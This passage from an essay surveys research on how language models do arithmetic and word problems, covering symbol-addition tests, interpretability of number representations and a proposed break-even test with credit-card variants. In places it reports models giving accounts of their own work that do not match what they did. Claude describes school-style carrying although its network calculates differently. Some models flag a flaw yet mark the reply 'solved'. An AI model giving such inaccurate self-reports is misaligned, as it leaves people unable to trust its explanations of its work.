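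If these findings hold for word problems, the working is least informative where the problem is easy. A strong model may not need to write anything to get $4,800, so the division it shows might not be how it got the answer. But few models could finish a problem with 30 dependent steps without writing down intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat a chain of thought as a stored state of the calculation, like scratch paper, instead of as an explanation to a reader. Such working can be essential to getting the answer without showing why the model chose those calculations.

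A model's explanation after it has answered is weaker evidence of how it solved a problem than the working it wrote along the way. For example, when asked how it added two numbers, Claude has described carrying digits, the method taught in school, although its network calculated the sum differently.

### Choosing an equation and carrying it out

Solving the two-card problem requires choosing to divide the extra fee by the difference in rates, then calculating 96 / 0.02. Written working might help with either step.

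In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separately measured how well models find the right expression and how well they calculate its value. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, another collection of simple word problems. When the models had to answer without written working, arithmetic limited their accuracy far more than finding the right expression did. Writing out the steps mainly improved the calculation and had little effect on the choice of expression.

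So a model may have largely chosen the formula by the time it writes its first line. "Fee divided by difference in rates" then shows which formula the model chose, but not whether it derived the formula from the two cards' returns or recalled it from other fee problems. This may be less true of reasoning models, which often try one equation, reject it and try another. Their rejected attempts can help show how they chose, provided they really used those attempts.

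### Sums in unfamiliar symbols

Plain addition only requires the model to carry out a rule it has met many times, without choosing which rule to use. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models pairs of whole numbers up to 2⁶⁴ (a 20-digit number). The models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary sums right. According to the published summary, accuracy fell to 7.5% or less when arbitrary symbols replaced the digits, swapping the two numbers changed whether the answer was right in up to 20% of cases, and giving the models the rule made their results worse. The summary concludes that the models match patterns and have not learned a robust rule.

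The team's detailed results, which also appear under the title *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025), contradict the 7.5% ceiling.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

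The last model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on long chains of thought from its reasoning model R1. It did slightly worse than Llama 3.3 on ordinary sums and much better on symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons at length before answering, did best of all. Models that write longer reasoning seem to do better on the symbol test, whatever it measures.

The test changes more than how the digits look. Its prompt introduces ten letters, lists 55 sums, such as d + d = a and v + v = du, and then gives instructions for adding in columns and two worked examples. The prompt doesn't specify that d stands for 1. The sum 1996 + 126 becomes dcce + dae, and a model has to find each pair of letters in the list, keep the columns aligned and carry. For ordinary digits, the prompt contains only the sum and a request to think step by step. A model also receives dcce as one or more tokens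 that may not match the individual letters, so it first has to split them correctly.

Tokens can't explain everything. Yan, Lu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B with familiar digits whose meanings had been swapped, so that 1 might stand for 0. For numbers of one to three digits, accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 55.4% with letters and 85.1% when digits kept their usual meanings. The model's learned associations with the digits probably interfered with the new rule. People would find this confusing too, but most could manage a two-digit sum with paper and enough time.

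Length also contributes to the collapse. As the numbers grew, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with letters fell from 55.4% to 24.3% for four to six digits, and to 9.4% for seven to nine. A model that adds each column correctly three times in four, whatever the length, would score about

0.75² ≈ 56%, 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% and 0.75⁸ ≈ 10%

on numbers of two, five and eight digits. These results look like a general procedure carried out very carelessly. However, another set of results for the same model in the same paper falls from 29.1% to 0.07% between the two shortest groups, which is much too steep for that explanation.

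Yan, Lu and colleagues also argue that if a model applies a rule, its accuracy on ordinary sums should decline steadily with length, and they report that accuracy sometimes drops and then recovers. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B show little recovery. The model got 91.4% of five-digit sums right, 79.3% of ten-digit sums and 71.3% of 15-digit sums, close to the 90.4%, 81.7% and 73.9% expected of a solver with 98% accuracy per column. The only sizeable rise is from 51.5% at 19 digits to 57.7% at 20. No number in the test exceeded 2⁶⁴, so every 20-digit number began with 1, which may have made those sums easier.

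Changing the order of the numbers gives better evidence against a general rule. The researchers looked for pairs in which a model consistently got A + B right and B + A wrong over ten attempts, and found 1,771 for Llama 3.3 70B. Independent slips would almost never produce such a pair. A rule for adding columns doesn't depend on which number comes first, so these errors suggest partial rules tied to particular strings of digits, or trouble aligning numbers of different lengths. The published counts are for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question only once, too few times to distinguish an effect of order from chance.

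A model may fail on long sums partly because it loses track of the columns. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that models trained on addition often fail sharply on sums longer than those in training. It also describes giving Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, an explicit marker for each digit's column. Markers like these can extend the range of lengths a model handles, even though they don't show it how to add or carry.

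The finding that supplying a rule lowers accuracy does not hold for every model and prompt. Yan, Lu and colleagues told models to add column by column from right to left and carry, and showed them two worked examples. The published figure, a loss of 29.49%, comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy at handling carries, as judged by another language model, fell from 74.5% to between 38.3% and 55.1%, depending on the length of the numbers in the examples. For Llama 3.2 11B, one version of the prompt raised accuracy at handling carries from 17.4% to 19.7%. When Qwen2.5-7B had to explain addition in its own words before answering, it scored 72.1%, close to its 74.5% with no rule.

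A model that already adds one way may do worse when a prompt makes it use another layout, just as Llama-3-8B did worse on word problems with unfamiliar headings. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to quote and follow a written program, and those models used it successfully on long sums. A model may therefore fail to carry out a rule given in a prompt even if it was already applying a rule of its own.

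### A similar test on reasoning models

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test that included two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave a dictionary mapping digits to new symbols, put spaces between the symbols and used numbers of only three to five digits. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, o1 and DeepSeek-V3 answered 100% of the questions correctly, R1 96% and GPT-4o 94%.

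GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had scored 9.6% and 16.1% on the longer symbol test. The shorter numbers, the separated symbols and the dictionary must have made this task much easier, because a model could use the dictionary to translate the sum into digits and then add normally. The models still had to apply an arbitrary dictionary invented for the test, and they couldn't have recalled the answers, so the earlier low scores don't mean that models can't follow a new rule.

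De Leeuw and colleagues then chose symbols that formed sentences. In one prompt, the words "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =, and the correct reply was 40896. On prompts like this, o1 got 94% right and DeepSeek-V3 88%, but R1 and GPT-4o got 40%. R1 answered the literal question instead of the sum in 10% of runs, and o1 in 6%.

The meaning of the words made a large difference to R1 and GPT-4o, even when they identified the operation as addition, though it should make none to someone applying the dictionary. But the test has only five sums, which each model attempted ten times per condition. The scores for R1 and GPT-4o are also identical in four of the five conditions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Since all four models date from early 2025 or before, the results don't show how reasoning models of late 2026 would perform.

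### What changes when a program does the arithmetic

A computer that runs a model's program follows the rules of arithmetic exactly, but it will calculate 96 / 0.03 just as reliably as 96 / 0.02.

A program also makes it easier to tell whether the written steps produce the answer. They do, unless the program prints a number the model already had or the model ignores its output. If the fees and rates are inputs, anyone can run the program on other cards and find where it fails, for example because the model left out the line that caps the higher rate.

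The program makes the chosen rule explicit but, like written steps, doesn't show whether the model derived the rule or recalled it.

Programs should help most when a model chooses the right operations but makes arithmetic mistakes, as the smaller models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did without written steps. That would explain why programs didn't help Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, if it already made few arithmetic mistakes there.

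## Measurements inside the network

A model's written steps can leave out calculations that determined its answer, so some researchers examine the calculations directly. They record the numbers inside the network while it works on a problem, then change some of those numbers and check whether the answer changes as expected.

### Finding information and testing whether the network uses it

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, about 30 in most of the models discussed here. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some more than others, and applies a simple function to the total to produce its activation.

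A hypothetical network solves two-card problems with only two neurons. The first neuron's activation is the difference between the two cash-back rates, and the second's is Card B's rate, both in percentage points. A final step divides the extra fee by the first activation and ignores the second. (Real neurons don't divide, but that doesn't affect the example.) For Card A and Card B, the activations are 2 and 3, and the network answers 96 / 0.02 = 4,800.

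A probe trained on the second neuron would recover Card B's rate perfectly, although the network never uses it.

A causal intervention can show which activations affect the answer. Changing the first activation from 2 to 4 lowers the answer from $4,800 to $2,400, while changing the second from 3 to 5 leaves it at $4,800. Researchers often use activation patching, which takes the new value from another run of the same network, such as one on a problem about two cards whose rates differ by 4 points. In a knockout, they set an activation to zero or to its average.

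Interventions on real networks are harder to interpret. Several neurons may carry the same information, so removing one may change nothing even though the network uses that information.

### Neurons that each favour a group of answers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for the mechanism behind basic arithmetic in four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. Every number was a single token, which in Llama 3 8B limits the numbers to 0 through 1,000.

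The team ran Llama 3 8B on one problem and replaced the output of one component at a time with that component's output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. Only a few attention heads, the separate units of the attention part, had much effect on the answer. They copied the two numbers and the operation to the final position, where feed-forward neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to calculate the results correctly.

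Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. No single pattern picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. For instance, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 and one for results ending in 8 would together give the highest scores to 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron for results from 120 to 165 would then raise 158 above the other two.

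Knockout experiments support this account. Removing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing neurons for several of a problem's patterns at once lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Pure memorisation is implausible because there are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, and the team studied 3,200 neurons for each operation, so most of these neurons must help with many different sums. By Hu and colleagues' criterion, a few thousand partial rules that training can easily cover would even count as reasoning by rules,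 as long as the numbers stay in this range.

The account explains correct answers better than mistakes. The researchers expected the model to fail when a problem matched too few of its heuristics, but the problems it got wrong matched more of them on average than the problems it got right. The heuristics did support the correct answer slightly more on problems the model got right. The categories are also approximate, since a neuron counted as implementing a heuristic if its strongest responses overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60%.

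### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and found something much more like an algorithm. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on four dials, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to make a full turn. A line combined with a dial forms a helix, like the thread of a screw. For a number a, the representation consists of a itself and the pair

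cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each dial, where T is the number of steps in a turn. That makes nine quantities in all. To add two numbers, the network combines their turns on each dial, as the small networks trained on clock arithmetic do. For 36 + 59, the dials would give the following.

| Steps in a full turn | 36 | 59 | Combined turn | Information about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
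| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The position on the line rules out 195. The 100-step dial and the line could together give the answer, but neighbouring numbers on that dial are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the 10-step dial they are 36° apart, so the same error would not change the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because dials make addition more accurate. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's position on the line was too noisy for accurate addition without the dials.

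To check that the networks use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced its internal representation of the changed number with the helix for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they used the real activations. A standard statistical summary with nine quantities raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

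In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the two turns. They suspect that it uses the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

but their evidence comes from what goes into this step and what comes out.

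The helix is also less successful outside addition and subtraction. It preserved less of the useful information than the nine-quantity summary when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve "x − a = 0" for x. These results are the most relevant to the two-card problem, which requires dividing and solving an equation.

### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They found two parallel paths for addition, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. An online review of the paper describes part of the mechanism, a pattern of activity that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. This pattern works like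 an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) notes that Claude describes adding by carrying the one. That description may simply come from the many explanations of the method in its training text. The evidence for the two paths is better but indirect, because the researchers traced them partly through a substitute network that is easier to interpret but can differ from the original.

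Other models seem to divide the work similarly. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute remainders, for example to determine whether the answer is odd or even.

These findings are more compatible than the words "heuristics" and "trigonometry" suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be reading the 10-step dial, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the line and the 100-step dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls with the same periods as the dials. When they replaced that activity with fitted curves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The individual neurons that Nikankin and colleagues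 described may be reading the number code that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. The two teams still disagree about whether the whole process counts as an algorithm, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that models may use this process alongside other methods.

These mechanisms all differ from the column addition that children learn at school, but they can still be reliable. If the estimate of a sum is always off by less than 5 and the last digit is always right, combining them always gives the correct answer. People also add without using columns, for example when they add 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1. Failing to find column addition inside a network is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general method.

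### What happens with longer numbers

A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to determine a short sum but not a long one. For a total of about 50,000, the estimate's error would have to be less than 5, or about one part in 10,000, to settle the middle digits.

In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers without writing out the steps. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing.

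The researchers propose that models first learn the shortcuts that need the fewest input digits. To measure how good a shortcut is, they set the digits it doesn't use to zero, multiply, and count how often the output digit is still correct. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9 = 72, so a shortcut that uses those two digits always gets it right. The 7 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 72, so no two-digit shortcut is reliable for it. Shortcuts that use few digits work well at both ends of the answer and badly in the middle, and the models' accuracy follows the same pattern.

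Deng and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn the algorithm for multiplication. But they measured accuracy, not activity inside the network. A person who did long multiplication carelessly might also get the first and last digits right more often than the middle ones. The last digit depends on one product, the middle digits depend on many products and carries, and an error in the middle seldom reaches the first digit.

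Their other experiments provide more support. When they trained the models to give four times the product, so that 13 × 10 was 520, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. Earlier exposure to ordinary multiplication therefore seems to have helped the models little. In another experiment, models learned to write out their working. They were most accurate with Egyptian multiplication, which works by repeated doubling, at 98.3%, compared with 86.3% with standard long multiplication and 73.1% without steps.

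Very high accuracy can also hide a missing part of the rule. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer network that Quirke and Barez trained to add five-digit numbers. It failed on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the units runs through all the other columns. For this to happen, the two units digits must add up to at least 10 and the digits in each of the other four columns must add up to exactly 9. If every digit is equally likely, the probability is

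0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045

or about one sum in 22,000. A network could get all of these wrong and still score more than 99.99%. Once researchers understand the mechanism, they know which rare cases to test.

### Two yes-or-no variables in a price question

Solving a word problem also requires working out how the quantities relate. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied this in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca was given a price and told to say yes only if it fell within a stated range, such as $1.30 to $8.55. It answered about 85% of these questions correctly.

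The team considered four procedures the model might be using. It could check whether the price is above the lower limit and combine the result with the rest of the question, or it could check both limits separately and say yes if the price passes both. It could also compare the price with the middle of the range, or treat the range as a single unit. All four procedures give the right answer to every question.

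Researchers can distinguish between the procedures by transplanting activations from one question to another. For example, if the range is $1.30 to $8.55, a price of $9.50 passes the lower check but fails the upper one. If Alpaca stores the two results separately, a researcher could replace the upper result with the one from a question about $3.50. The model should then answer yes, because the price would seem to pass both checks. The table shows how often such transplants produced the answer expected under each procedure.

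| Procedure | Predicted answer, best location | With a random choice of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Check both limits | 86% | about 50% |
| Compare with the middle of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Treat the range as one unit | 72% | about 60% |

Wu and colleagues trained a search program with 16.8 million adjustable numbers to find where Alpaca stored each variable. Such a flexible program can find a match by chance, and its accuracy sometimes reached 69% in an untrained network. But those matches disappeared when the researchers changed the questions, while the matches in Alpaca persisted. The predicted answer still appeared 95% of the time with a new price range, and 83% of the time when unrelated text came first or when the model had to answer "True" or "False".

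Alpaca therefore seems to represent the result of a comparison in a way that doesn't depend on the particular prices. This is good evidence against answer interpolation for this task, because interpolation would tie the result to specific numbers. But it doesn't show how the network makes each comparison, and the network could be using many narrow heuristics. The researchers also had to exclude ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors on them, although a general rule for comparing prices should work for those ranges too.

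A price-range question is much simpler than the two-card problem. It has only two possible answers, and the instruction includes the relation to check. In the card problem, the model has to find the relation itself.

### Choosing the operation and doing the calculation

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes two studies from 2025 that separate these steps inside the network. Cheng and colleagues found that written working mainly helps with calculation. They also found that models solving a word problem represent the operation before carrying it out, and that this representation is similar when the same problem is worded differently.

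Mamidanna and colleagues found that in direct arithmetic, the model calculates at the final token, and a small set of attention connections brings the numbers there. The same connections weren't enough for word problems or code, so the network needs other components to work out what the text means. That presumably includes matching each rate to the right card.

These findings make it more plausible that one part of a model's network selects the operation (dividing the fee by the difference in rates) and another part calculates 96 / 0.02. They don't show whether the selection relies on a general rule or on familiar phrases, because either could produce a representation of "divide" that persists when the problem is reworded.

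Naganna and colleagues tested whether models also use the same neurons for a calculation when it is written in different forms. They gave three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same one-step problems as symbols, Python code and short word problems. For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms.

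When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in these layers, the largest model, Llama 3 8B, could still add and subtract almost normally. This required keeping the neurons shared among the 100 to 500 highest-ranked in each layer. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing the same number at random. However, only 31% of these neurons on average fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three forms, although the categories overlapped considerably.

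Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication depended on the form of the problem, even though the forms shared neurons. It got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

To find out why the model solved some problems as code or words but not as symbols, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the shared neurons from among about 50 per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared mechanism, not from the use of a different one.

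But the transplant may have just supplied the answer. The researchers copied activity from layer 16 onward, and by layer 19 a probe could already recover the answer more than half the time. A correction in these layers shows that the later neurons can carry the right result in both forms, but not whether the model had earlier misread the numbers, chosen the wrong operation or calculated badly. The main transplant results also cover only problems in symbols, so they don't show that the same method could repair a failed word problem.

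### Inside an answer that changes

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied similar methods to full GSM8K problems. They wrote variants of 677 problems, changing the characters' names in 341 and the number format in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They ran three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on both versions at temperature zero, and counted a flip when a model got the original right and the variant wrong.

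| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after a name change | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips after a number-format change | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Average layer where the two runs first differ, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Average layer where the two runs first differ, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips corrected by activation patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
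| Flips corrected by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

These flip rates are surprisingly high, and other studies found much smaller effects from surface changes. The counts in the paper imply that the rates are shares of all pairs, so Mistral-7B must have got at least 63.1% of the problems wrong after the number format changed. Grading may be one cause, because a model that reads "dollars" in a question may answer "18 dollars", which a strict grading program could reject. The researchers also didn't count answers that changed from wrong to right or report a repeat baseline, so the rates don't show how much worse the models did overall.

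Han and colleagues looked for where the two runs diverged using the logit lens, which works out from the activity at each layer which token the model would choose if the network stopped there. The runs diverged two or three layers earlier on average when the answer flipped. That difference is statistically significant, but it is little help in predicting whether the answer to an individual problem will flip. A second measure, based on how often the gap between the runs grew from one layer to the next, did best for Mistral-7B. Given one flipped pair and one unflipped pair, it would identify the flipped one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

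The researchers then patched activations from the original problem into the variant, one layer at a time. This corrected most of the flips they tested in Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the new wording affects the answer through a few identifiable places in the network. Patching corrected almost none in the other two models. But deleting the feed-forward part of a single layer corrected 29 of the 60 flips in Qwen2.5-7B, where patching had corrected none. The researchers counted a flip as corrected if a deletion in any of the 28 layers worked, so each wrong answer had 28 chances to change. A deletion can also change the answer without removing the original cause of the error.

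Lasting repairs worked much less well. The researchers tried adding a fixed correction to the activations, retraining a few layers and editing individual weights. Even in Llama-3-8B, where patching had corrected 72% of the tested flips, the best repair corrected only 12%. Patching has the advantage of using activations from a run in which the model got the same problem right, whereas a repair has to work without such a run.

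Han and colleagues classify the failures as localised in Llama-3-8B, distributed in Mistral-7B and entangled in Qwen2.5-7B, and argue that these types predict how hard a failure is to repair. But they studied only one model of each type, so any other difference between the models could explain why some failures were harder to repair. Their analysis also focused on the token where the model gives its answer, and they acknowledge that a change in wording may affect an earlier reasoning step.

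## A test that could separate the accounts

Every account can explain a correct answer of $4,800, so a useful test needs versions of the card problem for which the accounts predict different answers. The test described here is a proposal, and its predictions are untested. Researchers would give a model the two-card problem and several altered versions, then compare its right and wrong answers with the pattern each account predicts.

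An earlier experiment found part of such a pattern. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles that people often get wrong by trusting their first thought. In one, the number of infected people in a city doubles every day and everyone is infected after 6 days, so half the city is infected after 5. As template matching predicts, new numbers made no significant difference to the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, but its average accuracy was only 10% when the team kept the wording similar and changed the mathematics, for example by having the number grow by the same amount each day.

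### The variants

Every version of the card problem would end with the same question, "At what yearly spending, if any, do the two cards leave the holder equally well off?" The words "if any" appear in every version, so they don't reveal which ones have no such amount.

| Change to the problem | Right answer | Signature error | Rule application | Template matching | Answer interpolation | Bundle of heuristics |
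|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card names | $4,800 | None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Rates of 2% and 2.5% | $19,200 | Far too low, such as $11,200 | Right | Right | Too low | Right for some numbers only |
| Mentions last year's $120 fee | $4,800 | $6,000 | Right | Right, or $6,000 | Near $4,800 | Sometimes $6,000 |
| 3% on the first $6,000, then 1% | $4,800 | None | Right | Right | Right | Usually right |
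| 3% on the first $3,000, then 1% | Never | $4,800 | Right | $4,800 | Near $4,800 | Often $4,800 |
| $96 fee on the 1% card, no fee on the 3% card | Never | $4,800 | Right | $4,800 | Near $4,800 | Often $4,800 |
| Card B pays 1% on the first $1,000, 2% on the second, and so on | $4,900 | Depends on the procedure recalled | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

No single row separates all four accounts. An answer of $4,800 where the right answer is "never" counts against rule application but is consistent with the other three accounts. The version with rates of 2% and 2.5% helps distinguish those three, because a template still gives the right answer, blending gives one that is far too low, and a bundle of heuristics might give $1,920.

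The answer $6,000 comes from dividing last year's fee by the rate gap (120 / 0.02), which shows that the model used the wrong fee, but not why. The model could have filled a template's blank with the wrong number, or it could have followed a heuristic that favours using every number in the text.

The two versions with a cap form a pair because their texts differ by one digit. With a $6,000 cap, Card B breaks even at $4,800, before the cap has any effect, and stays $24 ahead once spending passes $6,000. With a $3,000 cap, its extra reward stops at $60 and never covers the fee. A model that ignores caps answers $4,800 both times, while one that answers "never" whenever there is a cap gets only the $3,000 version right. To get both right, a model has to use the size of the cap.

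If the 1% card charges the fee, the equation is 0.01S − 96 = 0.03S, which gives S = −4,800. No one can spend a negative amount, so the 3% card is better at every level of spending. But a model could set up this equation correctly, lose the minus sign and answer $4,800. This version is therefore weaker evidence for template matching than the $3,000 cap, though the working may show whether the model lost the sign.

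In the version with rising rates, Card B pays the same as Card A on the first $1,000 of spending. It pays $10 more on the second $1,000, $20 more on the third and $30 more on the fourth. After $4,000 it is therefore $60 ahead, not counting the fee, and needs another $36. In the fifth $1,000 it pays 5% against Card A's 1%, so the remaining spending is

36 / 0.04 = 900

and the cards break even at $4,900. At that point Card B has paid $145, which leaves $49 after the fee, and Card A has also paid $49.

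Several wrong answers to this version would be informative. A template that uses the first two rates in the problem gives 96 / 0.01 = $9,600. A model that compares Card B with having no card gets $3,900. One that applies each new rate to all the spending so far gets $3,200. The scheme is unusual for a credit card, but many income taxes work in bands like this. A model that applied the method from tax problems would be using a very flexible template, if that still counts as a template.

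The right answer of $4,900 is also so close to $4,800, the answer to the ordinary problem, that a grader allowing a 5% margin would accept a model's recalled answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) avoided this by excluding problems for which a known shortcut gives nearly the right answer. Raising the fee to $120 would avoid it here, because rising rates would then break even at $5,400 and the ordinary problem with a 2-point gap at $6,000.

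### Scoring the answer "never"

A model can detect that a problem has no solution and still give a number. Yang and Wang tested 14 models, including several released in 2026, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing a value or assumption. In one impossible problem, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down, although the other data meant it must rise. The models had to end every reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

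Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of them, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version, but marked its reply "solved". The older Sonnet 5 failed to reject 27 of its 30. In 14 of those replies, it made a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. A model that simply ran a familiar procedure would not have made that check.

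In the card test, researchers would therefore need to sort the replies that answer $4,800 to the $3,000-cap version. Some may explain that Card B never breaks even and then still give the answer to the version without a cap. Others may discuss the cap but wrongly conclude that it makes no difference. Template matching best explains replies that never mention the cap, although the network may have used information that the written working leaves out. Because a reply can change position partway through, researchers could classify each one by its final position, a rule used in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

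People who don't know which model wrote each reply should sort the replies. Yang and Wang used AI raters that could not see the models' names. The raters agreed well (kappa of 0.89), but no human checked their categories.

The wording of the answer options also affects the results. When Yang and Wang retested four models, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect and a reason. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. A model can also reject an impossible problem without noticing the flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems and 14 valid ones, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was difficult to do by hand. A model's "never" on the $3,000 cap is therefore weak evidence unless it also answers $4,800 on the $6,000 cap.

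In another version of the problem, the usual procedure still gives the wrong answer, but the right answer is a number. Card B now pays 3% on the first $3,000 and 2% after that. Before the fee, it is $60 ahead at $3,000 of spending, and it gains 1% on any further spending. Covering the remaining $36 of the fee takes another $3,600 of spending, so the cards break even at $6,600. If a model answers $4,800 here, a bias against answering "never" can't explain the error.

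### Controls

The researchers would ask each question ten times to measure the repeat baseline, which would also help separate random slips from stable errors. Kutakh describes a problem that asks how many hours a week someone spends writing to pen pals. The correct answer is 3. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program in several rounds, it answered 6 on all eight attempts at the original problem, apparently because it counted letters received as well as letters sent. It was right every time when it reasoned in words or wrote a single program. An error this consistent is not a random slip, and it can depend on how the model is told to work.

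The question must name Card A as the alternative to Card B. Otherwise $3,200, the spending at which Card B breaks even with having no card, is a reasonable answer.

The versions also need numbers of similar difficulty. A model might get $19,200 wrong just because it has more digits than $4,800. A problem with a $384 fee and the usual 2-point gap between the rates also has the answer $19,200. If a model solves that problem but fails with rates of 2% and 2.5%, the length of the answer isn't the cause. Asking the model to compute 96 / 0.005 without the story would show whether the division is the cause.

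Changing a problem's numbers can also add steps. In one of the altered virus puzzles from Ma and colleagues, infections triple each day, and the solver must find when 1/27 of the city is infected. This requires going back three days from the end, because 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, whereas the original requires going back only one. The five models in the main experiment averaged 86.8% on the originals and 68.5% on the altered versions. The researchers say that only the numbers changed, but the extra steps could explain part of the drop.

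To check for ambiguity, several people who haven't seen the answer key would solve every version. Before looking at the models' answers, the researchers would drop any version that people read in different ways. The audit of irrelevant remarks in GSM-NoOp showed how much such a check can change a result. Careful instructions to the writers also help. Yan and colleagues told the writers of RoR-Bench to avoid questions such as one about a running race in space, because a solver might assume the race takes place inside a space station. In the card problem, the text should say that the cap applies to "the first $3,000 of spending each year", and that each rising rate applies only to its own $1,000.

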